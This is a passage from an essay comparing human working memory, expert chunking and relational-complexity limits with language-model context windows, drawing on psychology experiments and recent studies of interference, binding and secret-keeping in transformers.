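Chess experiments also forced a change in Chase and Simon's original theory, in which the labels for chunks stay in working memory. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five boards for five seconds each, and experts remembered more pieces than the theory allowed. One master practiced until he could reproduce nine boards with more than 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly, which would require 32 chunks of five pieces each.

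Gobet and Simon proposed that masters also use templates. A template is a pattern of perhaps a dozen pieces that often occur together, with slots for the details that vary from game to game. A master who recognizes a common position from its pawns and a few other pieces only has to fill in where the remaining bishop went. Templates are also linked to knowledge about how to play the position, so they help with thinking as well as memory.

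Some expert knowledge in chess is more abstract than a pattern of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang on strategic ideas such as the "bad bishop", which is stuck on squares of the same color as several pawns. An expert can use this idea to make sense of two boards that both have a bad bishop but otherwise look nothing alike.

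The two theories differ over whether experts mainly rely on practiced ways of making cues or on ready-made structures with slots. Delaney thinks both may be needed, and notes that long-term working memory is a verbal theory whose predictions are sometimes too vague to compare with the other theory's. Either way, experts have a fairly ordinary working memory and use long-term memory to store much of what they would otherwise have to hold in working memory.

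So four chunks is the wrong figure for what people can use in a field they know well. But the same research gives Bostrom some support. Chase and Ericsson thought fast access to a large memory was one reason experts seem "qualitatively superior" to novices. If so, fast access to far more material might make a machine seem qualitatively superior to an expert.

### What practice does not give

Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice. People can learn to memorize much faster, but memorizing is of limited use. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who took 50 hours to learn to memorize chess positions. This helped her put pieces back on the board, but not play the game. To reason with material, people have to store it in a form that suits how they will use it, which takes much longer to learn.

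Expert memory also stays mostly within its domain. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues report in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorizing 67,890 decimals of pi, had a normal digit span. Gobet and Simon describe a study from the 1920s in which top chess masters did better than other people only on memory tests that involved chess. Some transfer is possible with extra work. Rajan, a memorist who had specialized in digits, learned to repeat 26 symbols such as @ and # after eight practice sessions, but first had to practice turning each symbol into a digit.

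Another limitation matters more for the comparison with AI. Chase and Ericsson point out that skilled memory works only when people can anticipate what they will need to retrieve, because they have to attach the right cues as they store it. An auditor who reads a thousand invoices looking for duplicate payments may remember the suspicious ones well, but if someone asks a week later which invoices had a Sunday date, the auditor will probably have to read them all again. A model with the invoices in its context window still has the dates, even if no one expected the question.

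Speed also limited SF's memory for digits. He could turn digits into running times when they came at one per second, but at three per second his span fell to eight or nine, and he needed more than a year and a half of practice to do any better.

Basic working memory capacity may also still matter after years of training. Meinz and Hambrick (2010), in *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences*, tested pianists on sight-reading, or playing from a score they had never seen. The 57 pianists had between 260 and more than 31,000 hours of practice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice accounted for nearly half of the variation in how well they played. Pianists with more working memory capacity also did better than others with the same amount of practice, and Meinz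 and Hambrick found no sign that this advantage shrank as practice increased.

The psychology website Memory Key mentions an earlier study of 52 accomplished pianists in which working memory capacity had no effect on sight-reading. Capacity might matter less among highly skilled people, although Meinz and Hambrick's results don't suggest that. Sight-reading is a useful comparison because it resembles reading an unfamiliar document in a familiar field. The pianist knows the notation and style but hasn't studied the piece.

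If the argument from expertise were completely right, people and models would not differ in practice, because experts could solve the same problems in a useful amount of time. The evidence supports this only for fields that have experts, and for material that fits what they know. Models also learn a great deal in training, so expertise isn't an advantage unique to people. Even if the argument were completely right, people and models could still solve the problems by different methods.

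### A sheet of paper

People can also get around the limit by writing things down, which takes no training. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who led an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, raised this objection to Bostrom's claim that machines could clearly have much better working memories than ours. If working memory is like having a sheet of paper to one side, Grace wrote, people more or less have that already, though it could be better integrated with their thinking. If it means actively juggling ideas, Grace saw no extra reason to expect machines to do much better, and didn't know why human working memory is so small.

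The limit may be low because the work of relating items to each other grows quickly with their number. Comparing every item with every other takes 10 comparisons for five items and 36 for nine. If the mind also has to try the items in every possible order, five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880. That would explain why humans evolved a low limit, but it wouldn't stop a machine with much more computing power from handling more items at once.

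Notes can make a large difference. In one online discussion, a person recovering from a stroke described losing much of their working memory. They could still manage simple problems, but not ones with even a second level of indirection. About two weeks into the recovery, they thought of making lists and immediately felt enormously smarter. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how much notes can compensate for a damaged working memory. The same person thought that, because people are limited without such aids, machines could still be superhuman in a meaningful way.

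If written notes are a full substitute for a larger working memory, Grace's objection rules out a difference in principle. It also rules out a difference in practice, but only if working from notes doesn't take too long. It doesn't rule out a difference in method, because looking something up is not the same as having it in mind. The objection also doesn't show that people would understand the result.

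### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Grace. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Part of the argument comes from computer science. Any computer that can carry out a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil can carry out those operations too. Deutsch holds that minds are also programs, so no alien or AI could think in a way permanently closed to people. Aliens and AIs could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

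The science fiction writer Greg Egan makes a similar claim by comparing minds to computers. A 1980s Amiga could do any calculation that a modern iMac can, if its owner had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. Egan suspects that once a species has mastered abstract reasoning, others may think faster or have more facts at hand, but they won't have a fundamentally better set of tools.

Both arguments depend on Grace's sheet of paper. A computer with a small, fixed memory can't run every program, and neither can a person who can hold only four chunks in mind and has nothing to write on. The disks make the Amiga universal, and notes do the same for people.

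If people are allowed paper, the argument from computation does rule out a difference in principle. It does not rule out a difference in practice, because the dispute over context windows is about speed and memory. A person who needs 500 years to work out one token by hand can do what the model does in principle, but not in any useful way. Models could also reach their answers by different methods, just as two computers can run different programs.

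Deutsch's claim about explanation is stronger because, if true, it also rules out results that people could never understand, however long they had. The theorem about computers doesn't establish this, since it covers only running a program, not understanding it. Deutsch can reply that people carrying out the steps would also look for the ideas behind them and turn long stretches of calculation into single concepts, much as SF turned four digits into a mile time.

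But SF's method failed when the digits didn't fit anything he knew, and he had to invent new codes. No theorem guarantees that people will always find concepts that make a machine's result short enough to follow. If a result is too long for anyone to follow, people who have to decide this week whether to trust it won't understand it, even if, as Deutsch could say, they lack only memory and time.

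## The case that a context window is a store to consult rather than a working memory

A model's context window may be like the books a student brings to an open-book exam. The student can bring a thousand pages, but still has to find the right passage and think about it with an ordinary working memory. On this view, a model with a million tokens of context can look things up in a very large text, but can reason about only a small part of it at a time.

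Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, argue that even with a massive context window, the amount a model can actively process stays strictly bounded. They present the comparison with human working memory as an analogy for designing AI systems, not as a claim about how transformers work. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "working memory" for whatever manages the information in an agent's workspace during a task. It describes memory systems as forming, revising and retrieving entries, and as ranging from passive buffers to evolving knowledge bases. A plain context window is near the passive end, because it collects text in order and revises nothing.

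### Three candidates for a model's working memory

A transformer has three places where it could keep what it is working on. They differ in what they can hold, change and discard.

| Candidate | What it can hold | How the model can change it | When the contents go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached context | Keys and values for every token in the window | Only by adding more tokens | When outside software cuts or summarizes the text |
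| Residual stream | One vector of fixed length for each token | Every layer adds to it | When the model finishes processing that token |
| Chain of thought | Whatever the model writes, up to its output limit | By writing a correction further on | Often at the end of the model's turn |

The cached context is by far the largest, but the model can't edit it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, point out that a transformer's state at any token depends only on the text up to that token, so nothing later can alter it. Suppose a patient's record gives a blood pressure of 120 and, an hour later, 125. A nurse with a whiteboard would wipe off the 120, but the model's cache keeps both readings, and the model has to work out which is current every time it needs the answer.

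The residual stream comes closest to the usual meaning of working memory, because the model combines and transforms items there. But it lasts for only one token, whereas a person can keep a phone number in mind through several other thoughts.

A chain of thought can carry a result through thousands of steps, but it is slow because the model writes it one token at a time, and correcting a line doesn't erase the original. The chain is text in the context window, so it is a part of the store that the model writes for itself.

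None of the three does everything human working memory does, though together they may do much of it. The nearest human counterpart of the cached context is probably an expert's long-term working memory. But SF needed almost seven seconds to name one group of digits, while a model consults its cache for every token it processes. So a context window could be only a store and still give a model a large advantage over a person with a filing cabinet, provided the model reliably retrieves the right entry and uses it correctly.

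### Values that keep changing

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a bookkeeping task. A model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock; tools: plunger; visual art: Basquiat". Each of the 46 categories receives between 3 and 400 values, so the longest stream has 18,400 entries. The model must then give the latest value in every category.

Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. At 400 updates the largest still did fairly well, but accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models. Most of the wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Psychologists call this interference, the loss of access to one stored item because similar items compete with it. Telling the models to forget the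 earlier values helped only slightly.

A shortage of space can't explain the results. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream fixed and changed only how many categories the model had to track and report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% with all 46. A person looking up entries in a ledger would not become less accurate on each entry because there were more to look up. Across 30 models, larger ones resisted interference better, but the length of the context window made no detectable difference.

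Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3% as the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300. Accuracy on the first value stayed nearly perfect up to 50 values, then fell to 25% at 300. All 39 models did worse with the latest value than with the first. People in comparable experiments usually show the reverse, with new material disrupting their memory of the old.

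Claude 4.5 Opus is a striking exception to the averages. Chattaraj and Raj score each model by adding up its accuracy along a logarithmic scale of updates, with a maximum of about 188. On the latest value, Claude scored 170, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 91%, against 53% for GPT-5. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored only 22. A model would get that score by answering perfectly with 3 values and getting nothing right with 10 or more. Yet o1 could recall the first value perfectly after 300, so its low score might be due more to how the test collected answers than to a failure of memory. Claude's result is harder to dismiss, and suggests that transformers don't have to fail in this way.

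### Which value belongs to which name

Models can also lose track of information that doesn't change. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list that assigned one task to each name, as in "Anna: paint, Ben: cook", and then asked for one person's task. This requires binding, or keeping track of which value belongs to which item. They measured how many pairs a model could take before its recall accuracy fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance.

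In a test of 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, from GPT-2 (2019) to models released in 2024, one of the smallest could not reliably recall even a single pair. The others had limits between 3 pairs and 24, the most the test could measure. The median limit was 3 pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones.

For a closer look at size, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured 12 models with at most about 3 billion parameters more finely. The halfway point $K_{50}$ grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

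$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $c$ is a constant, so doubling a model's size raised its limit about 1.8 times. The pattern doesn't extend neatly to larger models. In the Pythia family, the limit stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million parameters to 12 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family it rose from 3 pairs to 24 and then fell to 16 in the largest model tested. Extrapolating to today's leading models would therefore be guesswork.

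Eight of the models had a median recall of 54% with eight pairs. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated filler before the question reduced it to 20%, and 256 tokens is a short text even for small models.

Low recall doesn't show whether the model has lost the pair or merely can't reach it. If a model retains a pair with probability $s$, reaches it with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses with a chance $b$ of being right, its recall is

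$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

Halving $s$ has exactly the same effect as halving $a$. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look inside the model.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) uses the n-back test, in which a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. In a 2-back test on the letters R, T, K, R, the answer for the last letter is "no match", because the letter two places back is T. The matching R three places back is a lure, and people make most of their false matches on lures.

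Gong tested 15 models on the $n$-back task, which asks whether a letter matches the one $n$ places earlier. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and came from families released by 2024. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of lures whose match was one place off, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Performance also declined as $n$ grew. If matches and non-matches were equally common, the median model's score would correspond to about 90% correct at 1-back and 60% at 6-back, where guessing gives 50%.

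The errors don't seem to come from attention being too blurred to pick out the right letter from its neighbors. When the models missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most were usually on the right letter. With lures, the heads attended to the lure, as they would if they were searching for the same letter, and the models should then have rejected it for being in the wrong place. At 2-back, a simple classifier that read the residual stream could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely could, so the models failed to use information they already had.

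Gong then intervened in the models. Making attention sharper barely helped. Removing half of the information about which letter each of the other items was, while leaving the right one intact, helped in 42 of 43 cases. A simplified version of Gong's formula shows why. Let $d'$ measure how well the model separates matches from non-matches, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the other letters' content that the researcher removes:

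$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is the useful signal, $\beta$ is the bias from lures, $\sigma_D$ is the noise from the other letters, and $\sigma_z$ is all other noise. The bias is negative because lures make non-matches look like matches. Removing the other letters' content weakens this bias and reduces the noise. The formula can't explain why removing half of that content worked better than removing all of it.

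This is the most direct evidence for the open-book view. The letters were all in the cache, and the models mostly found the right one. But they mixed up its content with that of other letters before answering, so the bottleneck was in the small workspace.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found similar interference in a range of models trained on ordinary text, yet a two-layer transformer could learn to do the tasks perfectly. Gong confirmed this for the n-back test. So the limit seems to come from what models learn in ordinary training rather than from the transformer architecture, and different training might remove it.

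### A secret that the model has not written down

People can think of a number and keep it to themselves. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do the same. They asked 17 models, released between 2024 and April 2025, to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After the same acknowledgement each time, they asked in separate trials whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model really has one number in mind and answers honestly, then

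$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost every question. A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model has secretly chosen a number, since a model that always answers yes to seven would also pass. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, mainly by answering yes to seven.

In a second game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. It answered them all without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a stable secret object, but that can explain only some of them, because GPT-4o still succeeded in only 27.5% of games when they told it the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings.

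A third test used a magic trick in which people choose four numbers, then copy, move and remove them in a set order. The last number left always equals one that they set aside near the start. Models that had to do this without writing out their reasoning got the two numbers to match in at most 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials.

Newer models have the same difficulty in ordinary chat. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) report it in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* for ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (November 2026) describes a similar problem with bulls-and-cows, a game of guessing a secret number.

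Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_ A _ E R". The word could be PAPER or WATER, and the conversation so far is the same either way. If the player asks whether the word is PAPER, the right answer depends on which word the model chose. But chat systems commonly discard private reasoning between turns, so the model receives only the conversation, without any reasoning in which it chose a word. Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a model can't answer consistently with an arbitrary secret that the conversation doesn't determine. A model can avoid this problem by arriving at the same word every time from the same opening, like a model that always picks seven when asked for a number.

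They also measured the problem in four open models with 20 billion to 235 billion parameters. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, out of five that fitted. The models confirmed their own word and rejected the rest in only 2% to 12% of games. When the models could keep a private note and rewrite it after every turn, the figure rose to between 76% and 100%. The notes were typically under 100 tokens.

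### How far the tests apply to the leading models

Most of these tests used small or old models, and newer models do much better on the simpler tasks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, the longest list in the test. The models were also close to perfect on 1-back to 3-back tests and on a task in which people in a story kept moving to new cities.

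These results weaken the claim that models have a working memory about as small as ours. They don't refute the evidence of interference, because the tasks were far easier than tracking a stream of thousands of updates. Even models with 8 billion parameters scored close to perfect, so the tasks couldn't show a large model's limit.

A second reply is that similar curves don't imply similar minds. Ravulapalli and Chadha give this warning about their own results. In Gong's experiments, a transformer with a single layer also got worse as $n$ grew, but for a different reason from the larger models. Wang and colleagues mostly failed to make their models' results more human by asking the models to imitate people with limited memories. Making the models summarize the material in four short entries and answer from those alone worked better. If researchers have to impose a limit in this way, the models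 probably don't share it with us.

The third reply is that a model can write its state down. Huang and colleagues call this an "architectural bypass" and compare it to using a calculator, which doesn't show that a student can do arithmetic. Their objection is fair if the question is what happens inside the model. But people do their hardest thinking with pencil and paper, and a comparison that allows them notes must also allow models a chain of thought. In the overwriting test, a model could keep a running list of the latest values and consult that instead of the whole stream. It would still have to pick out the newest version of the list, because older versions would stay in its context until something removed them.

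## The case that a small working memory improves thinking

People forget most of what they see and hear, while a model keeps even outdated entries in its context until something outside the model removes them. Hertwig and Todd (2003) argue in *More Is Not Always Better* that cognitive limits have benefits, in contrast to what they call the liability view, which treats forgetting as a weakness. One possible benefit is that people who can't keep every detail have to look for patterns that make the details unnecessary. A mind that can keep everything has less reason to look for such patterns, so it might reason worse than people do, or just differently.

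### Learning language in small pieces

Young children are worse than adults at almost every memory test, but they learn languages better. The psychologist Elissa Newport found that people who first saw American Sign Language between the ages of four and six ended up signing far better than those who first saw it after twelve. In 1990, she considered two explanations. Children may have a special ability for language that fades with age, or adults may do worse because their other mental abilities have grown, an idea Newport called "less is more".

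A better memory could make a language harder to learn. Suppose a language has a single word for "she threw them", with one part for who acted, one for the action and one for the objects. An adult who remembers the whole word and the whole scene has to work out which parts go with which pieces of the meaning. There are seven ways to pick one or more of the three parts and seven ways to pick pieces of the meaning, so there are 49 possible pairings. A child who catches only one part and one piece of meaning at a time has nine possible pairings to consider, including the three correct ones. An adult could also start with single parts, so the explanation works only if adults find it hard to ignore what they remember.

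Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, found a similar effect in a small neural network that read one word at a time and predicted the next. Its only memory was its previous internal state, which it received as an extra input at each step. Elman trained it on an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where the network has to remember "boys" to predict that the main verb, "see", will be plural.

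The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a distant subject and verb correctly but got a closer pair wrong. It succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. But children hear complex sentences from birth, so Elman also trained the network on the full language while limiting its memory. He erased its memory after every third or fourth word, lengthened the interval in stages to six or seven words, and finally stopped erasing it. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences, compared with five when the sentences were simple, but the network learned the language just as well.

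Elman's explanation is that a network with a three-word memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments. These are enough for it to learn to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Once it has learned these distinctions, there are far fewer wrong generalizations it could make from longer sentences.

Starting small can also backfire. Elman gives the example of a network learning to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the case where both are on doesn't appear until late in training, the network learns to answer "yes" when at least one is on, and typically can't unlearn it. Networks of this kind change only in small steps and don't store old examples, so early examples can greatly help or harm what they learn.

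Later work undermined Elman's main result. Rohde and Plaut, in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), found that similar networks could learn such languages without starting small. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they reported that starting small made learning worse as they made the language more like English. Large language models have since learned real grammar, which is far more complicated than Elman's, without ever being limited to a three-word memory.

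Elman's network ended up with an unrestricted memory and did well with it. Even if he was right, his result would support a small memory during learning and would be little evidence against a large one afterwards. A memory can also be too small. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model of rule learning, a learner with room for fewer than four or five items could find almost no patterns.

### Five envelopes or ten

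The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that a small working memory helps people notice that two things go together. In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000), he showed that small samples tend to exaggerate strong correlations, and that for correlations above 0.5, samples of about five to nine items are the most likely to do so. People who can consider only about seven cases at once should therefore find strong correlations easier to see.

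Suppose someone opens red and green envelopes, and 80% of them follow the rule that red ones contain a coin and green ones contain a button. If the two colors are equally common, the correlation between color and contents is 0.6. A cautious person might believe in the rule only if every envelope they remember follows it. The chance of that is $0.8^5$, or 33%, for someone who remembers five envelopes, and $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, for someone who remembers ten. The person with the smaller memory is three times as likely to notice the rule.

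In 2005, Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that Kareev had considered only cases in which a correlation exists, although people can also see one that isn't there. If color makes no difference, half the envelopes will follow the rule by chance, so five in a row will follow it 3% of the time and ten in a row 0.1% of the time. If real and imaginary rules are equally common, a person who believes in a rule is right 91% of the time if they remember five envelopes and 99% of the time if they remember ten.

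The comparison also depends on how much evidence people demand:

| When the person believes in the rule | Envelopes remembered | Notices a real rule | Sees a rule that isn't there | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every envelope follows it | 5 | 33% | 3% | 30 |
| Every envelope follows it | 10 | 11% | 0.1% | 11 |
| At least 80% follow it | 5 | 74% | 19% | 55 |
| At least 80% follow it | 10 | 68% | 5% | 62 |

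*A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation* (Anderson and Doherty, 2003) reports the same pattern in a simulation with a true correlation of 0.56. Samples of five did better than samples of ten when people required a sample correlation of at least 0.8 or 0.9, but worse with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7.

Kareev argued in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005) that the effect holds whether or not one takes into account how likely a detected correlation is to be real. But in the envelope example, the person who remembers ten can get the best result by being a little less strict. They then notice the real rule twice as often as the strict person who remembers five, with only slightly more false alarms. A small memory therefore helps only people who would otherwise be too strict. Cahan and Mor, in *Dysfunctional implications of narrow window theory*,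 add that estimates from small samples vary widely, so people with small memories will also miss some strong correlations and overestimate negligible ones.

Experiments with people gave mixed results. Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997), in *Through a Narrow Window*, had people predict which of two objects an envelope contained from its color. People with less working memory capacity predicted more accurately in an experiment with 112 people, and people who saw smaller samples predicted more accurately in another with 144. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2004), in *A Critique of the Small Sample Account of Covariation Detection*, ran two experiments with a longer version of the task. People with less capacity did better in the first but not in the second, and the researchers called the effect "weak and unstable". They also changed the correlation between color and object partway through.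 People who rely on a few recent cases should notice this change sooner, but those with more capacity adapted better in the first experiment, and there was no difference in the second.

In *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations* (2006), the same researchers suggested that people with less capacity may make simpler predictions, which can be an advantage. If 80% of envelopes follow the rule, someone who always predicts a coin for red and a button for green will be right 80% of the time. Someone who looks for a more complicated pattern, and so predicts the exception a fifth of the time, will be right only 68% of the time. On this explanation, people with small working memories do better because they waste less effort on patterns that don't exist, not because they see the correlation more clearly.

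### Habits that come from limits

Griffiths (2020) argues more broadly, in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, that limits on time, computation and communication explain much of what we think of as human intelligence. The argument doesn't require these limits to improve anyone's accuracy. People have short lives, so they have to learn from a few examples. Each person has a single brain of fixed power, so they have to break problems into parts. And because people can't copy what they know directly into another brain, they need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals.

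The Rubik's cube shows how computation changes the way a problem is solved. A computer search found that any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and a machine stores them in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a small booklet and other people can learn it. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards subgoals such as completing one side.

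Griffiths describes this trade-off with a formula from research on how to use limited computing power. A thinker chooses the computation $c$ that maximizes

$$\max_a \, E_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is how good the thinker expects the best available action $a$ to be, given what the computation has revealed about its possible outcomes $x$. The second is a penalty for the time and resources the computation uses. A chess player with two minutes left has to look for a sensible plan, such as attacking a weak pawn, because examining every line would take too long. As computation takes less time and fewer resources, the second term shrinks, and so does the need for such plans. Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien. The systems chose them for a small expected advantage many moves later, and no recognizable subgoal explained them.

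Griffiths expected machines without human limits to have "a different flavor of intelligence". Language models have since complicated this prediction, because they learn from text written by people with those limits. Their chains of thought are full of subgoals, analogies and other human habits. A model could therefore keep these habits even if its context window makes them unnecessary, or lose them if further training rewards other methods.

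This claim is about how each kind of thinker solves problems, and it doesn't imply that either can solve problems the other can't. But if people break problems into parts because they have to, a system that doesn't have to may produce solutions that aren't divided into parts people can follow.

### Memory in the weights and memory in the context

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the argument to language models in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had noted that children are extremely good at learning languages but remember almost nothing of their early years. Karpathy replied that people's poor memory is "a feature, not a bug", because it forces them to learn only what generalizes. A model, by contrast, can memorize a random string of characters after seeing it once or twice in training. Karpathy thinks this memorized material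 distracts models, and he would like to remove most of it. That would leave a "cognitive core", perhaps as small as a billion parameters, that keeps the ability to think and looks up the facts it needs.

Karpathy had seen something like this distraction while writing a small open-source version of ChatGPT. He had replaced a standard tool for training on several processors with his own code, and AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard tool back. Coding models have improved a lot since then, but the example shows how material from training can override what is in the model's context.

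Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He had noticed the same stubbornness in coding models but doubted that knowledge itself gets in the way. He wrote that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and much less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb". He also questioned the comparison with children, because they spend enormous amounts of time learning, may be born with a head start on language, and can't learn many of the harder things that adults can. He predicted that the idea of a cognitive core would prove wrong, but he accepted that there is a balance somewhere, since people with near-perfect memories can struggle to use them if they don't filter out what isn't worth remembering.

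Karpathy's complaint is about what a model stores in its weights (the parameters it learns in training), not about its context, which he compares to working memory. He said that a model asked about a book it saw in training gives a roughly correct answer from a "hazy recollection", but does much better with the relevant chapter in its context window.

Going by Patel's figures in the same interview, training already seems to force models to compress. By his estimate, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token of training text. That is far too little to keep most of the text word for word, so the model has to find patterns, much as SF had to turn digits into running times. In context, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Even the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash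 uses would be about 100,000 times the 0.07 bits. If tight limits lead a mind to generalize, a model already faces such a limit in training, before anyone gives it a long document.

Elman's argument also gives little reason to worry about long contexts. His network could get stuck on a bad theory partly because it couldn't go back to earlier examples. A model with all the examples in its context can reread them and try a completely different theory.

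A long context can still do harm in other ways. A model that finds a similar case in its context may copy the answer without working out the rule behind it. Irrelevant or outdated entries can also interfere with the right ones, and models often become less accurate as their inputs grow. But these problems come from how a model uses stored material, so it might avoid them by learning to ignore what it doesn't need, without having a smaller memory.

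### Cutting a model's memory

One experiment directly tested whether a smaller context makes models reason more like people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Players choose one of six potions, then guess which two or four ingredients it needs and in what order. They learn only whether the potion worked.

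A potion made from two of four ingredients has 12 possible recipes. Many people tried them in a fixed order, starting with the first ingredient and the second, then the first and the third, and so on. They then had to remember only the last attempt and the rule for choosing the next one, rather than every failure. People searched this way about 13 times per game on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of any model, at 3.6, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.5.

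The models had access to the full record of earlier attempts, so they had less need for a fixed order. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't use one, yet it brewed the right potion in 70% of its attempts, compared with 40% for people, and scored 99% on a surprise test at the end, compared with 64% for people. The other models did much worse than people on that test. GPT-5, for example, usually found one easy potion and kept making it.

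Molinaro and colleagues then let the models see only 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the game's 188 rounds. If a small memory makes people search systematically, the models should have started to do so too. Most of them became less accurate, and their searches became, if anything, less systematic.

Molinaro and colleagues call this a crude imitation of human memory. Twelve rounds of potions, ingredients and results are still far more than a person can keep in mind. The models had also learned to solve problems with much longer records, and had no chance to adapt to losing most of the record. People have had their whole lives to learn methods that suit a small working memory. A better test would train a model with a small memory from the start, as Elman did, and see whether it learns to search in order.

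## How many things people and transformers can relate at once

Bostrom expected minds with larger working memories to grasp complex relationships that people have to work out slowly. Whether they could depends on how many items they can relate in one step, not just how many they can hold. A mind that held forty wedding guests in memory but compared them only two at a time would still need many steps to find a good seating plan, just as people do.

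### Relations among one to five variables

In psychology, relational complexity is the number of variables a person must consider together in one step of reasoning. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998) that the complexity of the relations people can process in parallel describes the limits of working memory better than the number of items they can store.

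| Variables | Example |
|---|---|
| One | The dog is old |
| Two | The dog is older than the cat |
| Three | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Four | 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9 |

Changing any one of the four numbers in the last row makes the statement false, so a person has to consider all four to tell whether the statement is true. Halford and colleagues put the usual adult limit at one relation among four variables.

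In 2005, Halford and three other psychologists tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Suppose fertilizer adds 3 kilograms to a tomato plant's yield in the sun but only 1 kilogram in the shade. The effect of the fertilizer depends on the light, so the two factors interact, and the size of the interaction is 2 kilograms. If the same comparison with less water gives only half a kilogram, then the interaction itself depends on water, and three factors interact. Each new factor adds another comparison of this kind:

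$$I_k = I_{k-1}(\text{with the new factor}) - I_{k-1}(\text{without it})$$

A graph with two factors has four bars, and each additional factor doubles the number, so five factors need 32. The psychologists chose this task because all the factors interact, which makes it hard to split into easier parts. People were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. Its announcement includes a warning that workers who face too many variables may simplify the task and make the wrong decision.

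Klein's estimate of about three causal factors per mental simulation is close to the laboratory limit on how many things people can relate in one step. His estimate of about six steps is for how many they can chain together in their heads. Transformers also have both kinds of limit.

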